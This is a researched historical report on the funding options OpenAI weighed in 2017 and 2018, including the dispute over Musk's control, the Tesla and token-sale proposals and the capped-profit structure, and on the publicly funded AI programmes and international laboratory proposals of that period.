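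The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). Politicians were then asking whether Americans would share in the industry's profits. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast about the New Yorker article, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) mentioned an expected stock market listing at about $1 trillion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth around $50 billion. It would give the public a share of the profits, but a 5% shareholder does not normally decide what a company builds.

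## Which ways of paying for OpenAI were rejected in 2017 and 2018?

In July 2017 Brockman listed a for-profit company ahead of any government project, but OpenAI's leaders took another twenty months to set one up. In that time they considered six ways of paying for their work, including the charity they already had. They turned down two of the largest sums on offer, mainly because of who would have been in charge.

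### How much money they thought they needed

In an email to Musk on 12 July 2017, Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He compared the problem to particle physics, where cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small. He wrote that funding was "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control".

In the same email, Sutskever predicted that deep learning hardware would get ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would multiply its speed by at least 10,000. Nvidia's best AI chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast as its best of 2017 at the arithmetic that neural networks mostly use. A laboratory has to buy more chips when they improve more slowly than it expects. Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's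 *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. Part of that pays for serving customers, but the total is five times what Sutskever had expected all the hardware to cost.

The founders needed much less for the following year. In August 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million at the outset, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster for now. OpenAI published the entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's use of the journal in court. OpenAI's leaders worried mainly about the costs they expected several years later.

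Musk was more impatient. On 17 December 2018 Altman told him that OpenAI should have enough money to cover its spending for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was estimating what it would take to catch Google, and he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant compared with Google at zero.

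### The six options

| Option | Main proposer | Terms | Opponents | Stated reason or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofit | Altman, after the September 2017 talks | Donations only, with $100 million as the target for 2018 | Musk doubted that donors would pay | Donations fell well short of the target |
| For-profit under Musk's initial control | Musk | A majority of the shares, four of the first seven board seats, and the post of chief executive | Brockman and Sutskever | Risk of an "AGI dictatorship" |
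| Merger with Cerebras | Brockman and Sutskever | A merger with the chip firm, or a purchase through Tesla | Brockman and Sutskever disliked using Tesla | No known decision; the idea lapsed |
| Joining Tesla | Musk | A $1 billion budget at once, growing exponentially | Brockman, Sutskever and staff | Tesla's duty to its shareholders; staff did not want to work there |
| Sale of digital tokens | Altman and Brockman, according to Musk | $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary | Some safety staff, then Musk | Loss of credibility; possible unintended effects |
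| Capped-profit company | Altman | A ceiling on investors' returns, with the nonprofit in control | Musk doubted that it could raise enough | Adopted in March 2019 |

OpenAI considered merging with Cerebras, a startup designing an AI chip as large as a whole silicon wafer, though more to get computers than to pay for them. Sutskever thought exclusive access to the chip would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger" on 13 July 2017. Data Center Dynamics reports that an email from Sutskever listed negotiating merger terms and further due diligence as items to discuss. The plan probably lapsed when the talks about a for-profit failed, since a charity that received $33 million that year could hardly buy a chip company. By March 2018 OpenAI was only waiting to test the chip.

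### The company Musk would have controlled

On 11 August 2017, after OpenAI's program beat leading Dota 2 players, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

The founders easily agreed on a legal form. According to notes of a September call, Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". By a B-corp they meant a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Sutskever preferred a B-corp to an ordinary company beside the nonprofit, because an ordinary company would not be "beholden" to the mission. Musk agreed, and said the nonprofit should survive "in some form". On 15 September Birchall, Musk's money manager, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence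 Technologies, Inc.

They found it much harder to divide the shares. In August, Brockman still favoured an equal split. By September, he and Sutskever were proposing 51.20% for Musk and 11.01% each for themselves and Altman, which left just under 16% for employees. Field also reports that Brockman sent Musk a proposed division that month and Musk answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." If this was the same proposal, Musk was objecting to a split that already gave him a majority.

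Brockman testified that Musk believed his business experience entitled him to most of the company. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Brockman described a meeting at which Musk rejected the proposed shares, threatened to withhold funding and left. Brockman also said that Musk wanted control partly to raise $80 billion for a settlement on Mars. A 51.2% stake would be worth that much only if the company were worth about $156 billion.

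The board seats mattered more than the shares, because the board would run the company. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, so the other three together could have tied a vote with him. Musk asked for four seats out of seven. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, when his four seats would be a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". In 2026, Bloomberg reported, he told the jury that he had also meant his majority of the shares to shrink quickly.

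Under the rules Musk proposed, however, he could have stopped the board from growing. Adding or removing a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked the change, and Musk would have named four. The rule would also have protected the other founders, since two of them could have stopped him from adding more of his allies to the board. But Musk would have kept his majority for as long as his appointees wanted him to.

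Zilis had already told Musk in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after two or three years, whatever happened to them. They were also willing to give Musk more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. Musk replied, "This is very annoying," and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

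### The warning of 20 September

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email he had written with Brockman. He wrote that the two of them had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realised they had been careless about what success would mean for the world.

They had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they replied that he had behaved otherwise during the negotiation. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.

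Musk had argued that Brockman and Sutskever had a safeguard because they could always leave. A laboratory that needs its researchers has to listen to them, but the two men thought this would stop being true once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. Musk's argument held up well in the early years. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. The threat to leave would be much weaker against an owner whose AI could do the researchers' work.

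Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they had let the prospect of getting rich within two or three years drive their decisions. They credited Altman with holding firm on control, but they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive either, and wrote that his reasons kept changing.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". His complaint was reasonable, since few people donate to a charity to train a team that then leaves to found a business. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

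According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. But Altman was Musk's opponent in a lawsuit. The September email is better evidence, because its writers still hoped to work with Musk and had offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire.

### Donors and investors

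With the talks over, OpenAI's leaders went back to asking for donations. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions, apart from the larger gift that Karnofsky might make. In October, according to OpenAI, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time or recruit its staff. They never agreed, partly because they doubted the nonprofit could raise enough.

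Musk doubted it too. In the November journal entry, Brockman wrote that Musk said he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, that Bill Gates had never even stopped by the office, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. Musk added that he could raise a billion dollars for Tesla in a week, despite the state of its finances.

In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had been able to convince reputable people that AGI could arrive within ten years. Among those people he found "appetite for donations" but "very large appetite for investments". The comparison is useful evidence because the same people had heard the same case from the same speakers. But Brockman gave no amounts, and people who express interest in a meeting may not go on to provide money. In the same email, he still wrote that OpenAI should try its best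 to stay a nonprofit because its duty "should be to humanity".

Later events mostly supported his view. Donations in 2018 fell well short of OpenAI's target, while Reid Hoffman's foundation invested several times as much in the new company as it had given the nonprofit. The venture firm Khosla Ventures, another early investor, made an initial investment twice as large as any it had made before, according to Fortune (2026).

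### Tesla and the token sale

Within weeks of the September quarrel, Musk proposed that Tesla fund OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. He also said it was a happy accident that the separate for-profit had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the fullest argument for attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk had hired him away from OpenAI in June 2017 to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In an email on 31 January 2018, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not match Google, which could copy anything OpenAI published. He thought that if OpenAI became a company by itself, building a product would distract it from research, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. Tesla already had cars on the road with computers and internet connections.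 Karpathy argued that with OpenAI's help, Tesla could have full self-driving in two or three years, sell many more cars and use the revenue to pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was exactly right.

Tesla's money was less certain than Musk and Karpathy implied. The company lost about $2 billion in 2017 and was struggling to produce its Model 3. By 2021 it still did not have a car that could drive itself without supervision. But neither Brockman nor Sutskever is known to have objected on these grounds. In September they warned that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest possible return, which was not OpenAI's mission. In November Sutskever said he did not want to be locked into Tesla, and Brockman wrote that they would rather stay a nonprofit. Because Musk ran Tesla, the merger would have given him the authority they had just refused him.

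A token sale seemed to avoid both problems. In an initial coin offering (ICO), an organisation sells digital tokens to the public, usually before it has a product, and buyers hope to use them later or resell them. Tokens don't have to carry voting rights, so OpenAI could have raised money without giving an investor control. Zilis later described the plan as an instrument for buying compute in advance.

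OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency. The record sale of the period, by a firm developing a system called EOS, raised about $4 billion over a year. On 21 January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects, and that he planned to consult all the staff. Ten days later Musk wrote that he would not support the sale, which would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

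In a November 2024 court filing, Musk said that Altman and Brockman had proposed the initial coin offering (ICO) and that he had stopped it, according to CryptoSlate's *Court filings reveal Elon Musk blocked OpenAI's ICO plans*. At the 2026 trial, he said of cryptocurrencies that "most of them are scams", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI says that he first endorsed the ICO and told Altman and Brockman they had solved their funding problem. Both accounts could be true if he changed his mind. Brockman replied at the time that Musk's decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking", so the plan was already losing support.

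Musk announced his departure three weeks after turning down the sale. He told OpenAI's staff that they should pursue their own plan for raising billions, and that he would work on AI at Tesla.

### A company with a ceiling on profits

By March 2018 Altman was already considering a different structure, in which four or five large companies would invest and could earn back at most 50 times what they put in. Zilis told Musk that the companies seemed willing mainly because they wanted access to OpenAI's work.

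OpenAI announced the finished version, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the business while the others supply money or labour and have little say. The nonprofit's board controlled it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, twice the limit Altman had considered a year earlier, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. An investment of $10 million could therefore return up to $1 billion. Employees could also hold shares, which helped OpenAI compete on pay. Brockman had told Musk that pay was almost always the reason OpenAI lost recruits.

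OpenAI added several rules to protect the mission:

- The partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came before its duty to make money for investors.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the partnership.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.

In August 2018, Altman sent Musk the term sheet, which summarized the conditions for investors. In a box at the top, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because, it said, nobody knew what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI added that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Altman told Musk that he did not plan to take any shares himself, though he might want some if OpenAI built something valuable that was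 not AGI.

The comparison with a donation was fair about the risk and investors' lack of power but misleading about the possible reward, because very few venture investments return 100 times the money. An investor who saw a 2% chance of reaching the 100-fold ceiling, and expected nothing otherwise, could still expect to double their money on average. A donor gets a tax deduction and no share of the profits. The warning probably also had a legal purpose, since investors who accepted those terms would find it harder to sue if the board put the mission first.

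The limit on returns lasted less than seven years. OpenAI removed it and replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation, completing the conversion in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. Musk had registered a company with the same legal form in 2017.

### Was a for-profit the only way?

Altman testified in May 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI. He was largely right that donors would not provide it. The billions OpenAI later spent came from Microsoft and other backers who, as Fortune (2025) explains, would not donate such sums and wanted a financial return.

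Brockman and Sutskever preferred a company before they had fully tested how much the nonprofit could raise. Brockman wrote in his journal on 6 November 2017 that they "truly want the b-corp". OpenAI's leaders tried again to raise donations over the following months. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, writes that the founders also wanted a for-profit to attract talented staff, so they had a reason to prefer one even if donors had given more.

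Altman's claim also depends on OpenAI's goals. It needed billions because it wanted to build AGI and keep up with Google. A charity with $50 million a year could have done a great deal of safety research. The founders would have answered that such a charity would have little influence over whoever built AGI, and Open Philanthropy paid to be close to OpenAI for the same reason.

Of the five options that OpenAI did not adopt in the end, only the donor-funded nonprofit clearly failed for lack of money. Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's proposed company because of a dispute over control. They rejected joining Tesla partly for the same reason and partly because of Tesla's duty to its shareholders. The token sale failed mainly because of worries about credibility and side effects. OpenAI's leaders wanted a company because they needed money, and they ended up with one under a nonprofit board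 because of the dispute over control.

OpenAI's other leaders took a risk by refusing Musk. They had told him that joining forces gave them the best chance of success, he had already held back a quarterly donation, and they could not know that Microsoft would later invest billions.

None of the six options would have given a public institution any say in OpenAI. In the November 2017 journal entry, Brockman ranked what he and Sutskever might do next. He put a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something of their own third. He did not include the government project from his July list.

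## What did publicly funded AI programmes of the time set out to do?

Governments were already spending large sums on AI research while OpenAI's founders argued over who would control their company. In its 2016 report, the White House council put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015, two and a half times what DeepMind spent in 2017. Britain, Canada and China started national programmes or institutes between 2014 and 2018. The four governments wanted economic growth, trained researchers and, in China and the United States, military strength. None gave the danger of AGI as a reason for the spending.

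| Programme | Start | Public money | Main purpose | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, UK | Announced March 2014 | £42 million over five years | Data science, with AI added in 2017 | Five universities and a research council |
| Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | March 2017 | C$125 million over five years | Keeping and training researchers | CIFAR, a research charity |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, China | July 2017 | No total in the plan | World leadership in AI by 2030 | Ministry of Science and Technology |
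| AI Next, US | September 2018 | More than $2 billion over several years | More adaptable and reliable AI | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Beijing Academy of AI | November 2018 | — | Basic research and talent | Science ministry and city government, with universities and companies |

### Britain and Canada

Britain's Alan Turing Institute began with a letter to the prime minister from Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute*, he wrote about an "Age of Algorithms" and the country's growing need for people who understood them. The chancellor, George Osborne, soon announced the institute, two months after Google bought DeepMind. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford named a key founder of Alan Turing Institute*, the business secretary, Vince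 Cable, says it will attract the best data scientists and find new uses for big data in a "fast moving, competitive world". The institute added AI to its remit only in 2017, on a government recommendation, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*.

Canada was losing AI researchers to American companies. Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's startup in March 2013, and others then hired Canadian professors and students. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* reports that university administrators and company executives lobbied the government together for AI funding. The 2017 budget provided it, paying for research chairs and supporting three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the new Vector Institute in Toronto. In the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the finance minister, Bill Morneau, talked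 about "good, well-paying middle-class jobs". George Washington University's *Canada AI Strategy* lists developing ideas about AI's economic, ethical, policy and legal implications as one of the strategy's four goals. Researchers could have studied AI risk under that goal, but it was a small part of the plan.

CIFAR, the largely public funder that ran the strategy, had supported Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun since 2004, when most of their colleagues ignored neural networks. Its support helped sustain deep learning research until companies wanted it.

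Both programmes were small by the standards of a private lab, and neither government was trying to build anything on DeepMind's scale. The Turing Institute's grant was £8.4 million a year, less than a tenth of DeepMind's staff costs in 2016. Canada's strategy provided roughly US$19 million a year for three cities, about two-thirds of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

These cases also show how requests to governments succeed. Walport worked inside government and asked for a national institute. The Canadians had a problem that any minister could understand and universities ready to spend the money. Altman's essays contained no budget, no host institution and no benefit that a politician could announce publicly.

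### DARPA and the federal research plan

DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s. When DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, it divided this history into waves. Early programs followed rules written by people. From the 1990s, machine learning systems found patterns in large amounts of data, but coped badly with change and could not explain their results. DARPA wanted a third wave of machines that could recognise new situations and adapt to them.

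Steven Walker, DARPA's director, hoped that machines could "acquire human-like communication and reasoning capabilities", which sounds much like AGI. The planned work was more ordinary. DARPA wanted to vet people for security clearances within a week and approve software for use within a day. It also wanted AI that was harder to attack and needed less power and data. A linked scheme would give researchers 18 months to find out whether a new idea was feasible.

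The $2 billion included existing programmes as well as new ones. According to news reports at the time, it was to be spent over five years, which would be about $400 million a year, close to DeepMind's spending in 2017. But DARPA was running more than 20 programmes to advance AI and over 60 more that applied it, so the money went to dozens of separate teams, most of them at universities and contractors.

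According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker also promised to build on private work and to take on problems with "too little financial return for industry in the short term". By that rule, DARPA had little reason to start a competitor to DeepMind, which Google was already funding.

The closest thing to a federal programme on AGI risk was a passage in a research plan that the White House published alongside its 2016 report. The plan listed general-purpose AI among the subjects that deserved long-term investment. It also briefly discussed long-term safety, covering machines that improve themselves and the problem of giving them goals that match people's. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, called the White House's interest in research on longer-term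 capabilities "very promising". But the plan only set priorities and gave no agency any money.

### China's plan and the Beijing academy

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its AI plan on 20 July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. Government money would guide the effort, but the market would play the dominant part in allocating resources.

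The State Council's plan did address risk. It called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way and for a system to supervise it. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term. The plan also promised to study "robot alienation" with other countries. It does not define the term, which may refer to machines that turn against their makers' purposes.

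*China's Cognitive AI Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the plan named general AI as a key to leading the world in AI. That gives Altman's story about a Chinese AGI project slightly more support, though general AI was only one of the plan's many subjects. A study by the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the US government, could confirm only that the Chinese government spent at least $138 million on AI research outside defence. The total was probably higher. Much of the money that Chinese officials announced for AI came through state investment funds, which the institute could not compare with American research budgets.

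The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed on 14 November 2018. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), its backers included Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu and ByteDance. The academy planned to support 300 leading researchers over three years and let them choose their own projects, apart from subjects on an unpublished list. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) puts the grant at more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) per person each year. Of the first 65 people chosen, only four worked in the private sector.

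The academy, a state-backed laboratory, came closest to being an exception among these programmes. In May 2019, within six months of the academy's opening, its research centre for AI ethics and safety, led by Zeng Yi, published the Beijing AI Principles. The principles encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, using those terms. This was only one of the academy's interests, and its founders mainly wanted Beijing to become a world centre for AI. In June 2021 the academy unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which showed that a public institute could also organise a very large training run.

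In late 2020 the city and the science ministry backed a second institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose sole mission is to build AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has justified the work on grounds of national strength. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that he has compared it to "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme of the 1950s to 1970s to build nuclear weapons and reach space.

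### What the Pentagon's scientists thought of AGI

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, reported to the Pentagon on AI. The group distinguished AI, which does particular tasks, from AGI, which would pursue long-term goals of its own. It considered AI essential to future weapons and recommended continued spending on basic research. It wrote that existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards AGI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

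JASON thought people were worried about the wrong thing. It cited Musk's remark about humanity's biggest existential threat as an example, and traced such fears to "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI". According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON also thought AGI's visibility was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* therefore recommends that the Pentagon keep its AGI research modest and put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

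JASON gave the most direct official advice of the period on whether the US military should build AGI, and it amounted to "not now". Anyone in the Pentagon who wanted a large AGI project would have had to explain why JASON was wrong. The advice was not binding, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that the department considered such reports carefully when deciding what to fund.

JASON warned that deep neural networks fail in ways that engineers have little intuition for, and that nobody knew how to verify them as one verifies other software. It called this a possible obstacle to using them in weapons. Stuart Russell and his colleagues had listed some of the same problems two years earlier, but JASON did not connect them with a loss of control.

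The group mistakenly treated AGI as a small field making little progress, separate from the fast-advancing field of deep learning, when DeepMind and OpenAI were using deep learning to pursue AGI. This may be because it received only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and most academics then considered AGI distant and marginal to their subject.

Later advisers were much more alarmed, but by then private labs had built the systems that changed their minds. A report commissioned by the US government warned in March 2024 that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. A year later, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, advised senators that the government should have plans ready in case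 people lost control of an AI.

### Who was working on AGI

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to find every AGI project in the world for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He identified 45, most of them at universities or companies. The academic groups usually wanted to advance knowledge and did little about safety. The companies more often spoke of benefiting humanity and were more active on safety, and DeepMind and OpenAI fit this pattern.

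The earlier count of AGI projects was too low. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also searched databases of companies and computer code, and concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. They found 72 in 2020, about half of them in private corporations, with universities the next most common setting. They found no large government project, and inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

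Governments did run some small efforts. One of the original 45 projects was at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency, but it apparently stopped when its leader left. The 2020 list of 72 projects includes two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine of the 72 had some link to a military, mostly through grants for basic research.

Public money also funded two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both based in Lausanne. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The Swiss government funded Blue Brain, and the European Union paid about €400 million towards the Human Brain Project between 2013 and 2023. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted them because they regard a computer simulation of a whole brain as a kind of AGI. The projects' scientists, however, mainly wanted to understand the brain and its diseases. Europe had shown it would pay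 for a decade of very ambitious computing research if scientists promised medical results.

The surveys used only published information, mostly in English, and six of the projects active in 2017 had no public website until later. The surveys could therefore have missed a secret government programme, as JASON could have. But a large programme would have needed many of the few researchers that Google, Facebook and OpenAI were competing to hire, and somebody would probably have noticed them leave.

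### Three requests for an international laboratory

Gary Marcus called for an AI project modelled on CERN six years before Hassabis first publicly asked for one. In his article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus wrote that a program that reads has to parse sentences, connect their content with existing knowledge, and infer what the writer left unsaid. He considered each of these tasks a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. He described OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, as "tiny by comparison" with CERN and its thousands of scientists.

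Marcus thought AI was overrated, so he had no reason to mention a catastrophe. He pointed out that deep learning systems could mistake a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus, while his three-year-old daughter had just invented a new way to climb off a chair. He wanted a public laboratory because he believed private ones were failing. Anyone worried about AGI who wanted a public laboratory would have had the opposite reason, that private ones might succeed.

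A group of European machine learning researchers asked for more, and in far more detail. Their ELLIS (2018) letter, published on 24 April, proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. Member states would set it up by agreement, as they had the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Each site would need around €100 million for buildings and equipment, plus an annual budget rising to €30 million within a decade. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and a company, and start businesses based on their discoveries.

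The signatories worried that American firms were hiring Europe's best scientists. They wrote that there was "no shortage of funding for AI research" but that outstanding people were extremely hard to attract, a difficulty Greg Brockman had also met while recruiting for OpenAI. In a later addition, they argued that machine learning offered the best chance to "approach human-level general intelligence", presenting this as an attraction without discussing its dangers.

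CLAIRE, which followed on 18 June, covered all of AI and asked for the most money. Its organisers wanted a central hub with "Google-scale" computing, where scientists would stay for limited periods so that other laboratories did not lose their staff. They put the cost at about ten times that of a European "flagship" project such as the Human Brain Project, for at least ten years. The flagships had planned budgets of about €1 billion each, so CLAIRE would need roughly €10 billion, or €1 billion a year, about the same as CERN. The organisers hoped that combining learning with logical reasoning would make AI more reliable and safe, but by this they meant AI that worked properly, and they gave no sign of fearing a superintelligence.

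Both groups got much less than they wanted. The European Commission's networks of existing laboratories cost €50 million, about half a percent of what CLAIRE wanted. ELLIS's founders could not wait for a treaty, so they set it up as a professional association on 6 December 2018, according to the University of Edinburgh's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) launched* (2018). Amazon, Siemens and DeepMind were among the companies that promised support. The first ELLIS institute opened in Tübingen in 2023, after a private foundation pledged €100 million. So even scientists with a detailed plan, hundreds of signatures and an argument about competitiveness did not persuade governments to found a CERN for AI. Citing the risk of AGI as well would probably not have helped them in 2018, when most officials thought AGI was decades away.

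### The atomic bomb and the particle accelerator

Governments have built laboratories on this scale before, for the Manhattan Project and at CERN. Those projects began under very different conditions, and AGI research had few of the advantages of either.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942 | CERN, 1954 | AGI, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Physicists had estimated how much uranium a bomb needed | Physicists agreed on the need for bigger accelerators and could design them | Forecasts differed by decades, and nobody had a design |
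| Military urgency | Fear of a German bomb | None; its convention rules out military work | JASON advised a modest effort |
| Commercial demand | No private market for bombs | No private market for giant accelerators | Companies competed for researchers |
| Sponsors inside government | Vannevar Bush, who had access to Roosevelt | Pierre Auger at UNESCO and officials in several states | One plausible candidate, Jason Matheny |

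The decisive scientific step towards the bomb was a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. In March 1940 they estimated that a bomb might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was too low, but it turned a vague possibility into an engineering problem. A British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt that October. Nobody could do a similar calculation for AGI. Ilya Sutskever's forecast of less than $10 billion in hardware came closest, but it depended on an algorithm he had not found yet.

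With no enemy to justify the project, European states created CERN to rebuild their physics and stop scientists from leaving for America, as The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) explains. The ELLIS group had similar reasons. The main difference was that Google and Facebook were already funding AI research and offering better pay, whereas no company wanted a 28 GeV proton accelerator, so governments had to share the cost or do without.

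AGI had a possible sponsor in Washington, Jason Matheny, who had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. From 2015 to 2018 he directed IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. He also helped lead the 2016 federal AI research plan, which may be why the plan covered long-term safety. But as IARPA's director he lacked the power to found a laboratory and the direct access to a president that Vannevar Bush once had.

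The comparison has limits because scientific agreement and official support came partly from people's efforts. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum for a government, and the British committee's job was to find out whether they were right. No government asked a similar committee in 2015 what it would take to build or control AGI, so official inaction partly explains the lack of agreement. JASON came closest, but it studied what AI could do for the Pentagon.

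Commercial interest does not always keep governments out of a field. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public Human Genome Project. The US government kept funding the project, and its scientists sped up, largely because they wanted the data to be free for everyone. But the public project had started eight years before Celera, whereas in AI the private labs were first.

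Both laboratories succeeded, at least on their own terms, so a fair comparison would also include failures. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme that aimed at machine intelligence, and Japan ran its Fifth Generation project over much the same period. Neither produced the thinking machines its planners had hoped for, which gave officials who remembered them good reason to distrust the next request for billions.

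The scientists who persuaded the US government to build the atomic bomb had almost no influence over its use, so the Manhattan Project doesn't show that public ownership would have made AGI safer either. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Truman did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

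### National projects since 2025

Governments have since become much keener on large AI projects, and often compare them to earlier scientific projects. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", huge computing centres paid for jointly by states and companies, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. That November the Commission started RAISE, a €107 million pilot to help scientists use and develop AI. The same month, Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up scientific research, and likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. China has gone furthest towards a state effort on AGI itself, which is now a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning, according to the Jamestown Foundation's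 *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The European and American projects mainly offer computing and data to researchers and companies. They leave the building of AGI in private hands, which Hassabis was still asking to change in January 2026.

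## How do participants, critics and scholars explain the outcome?

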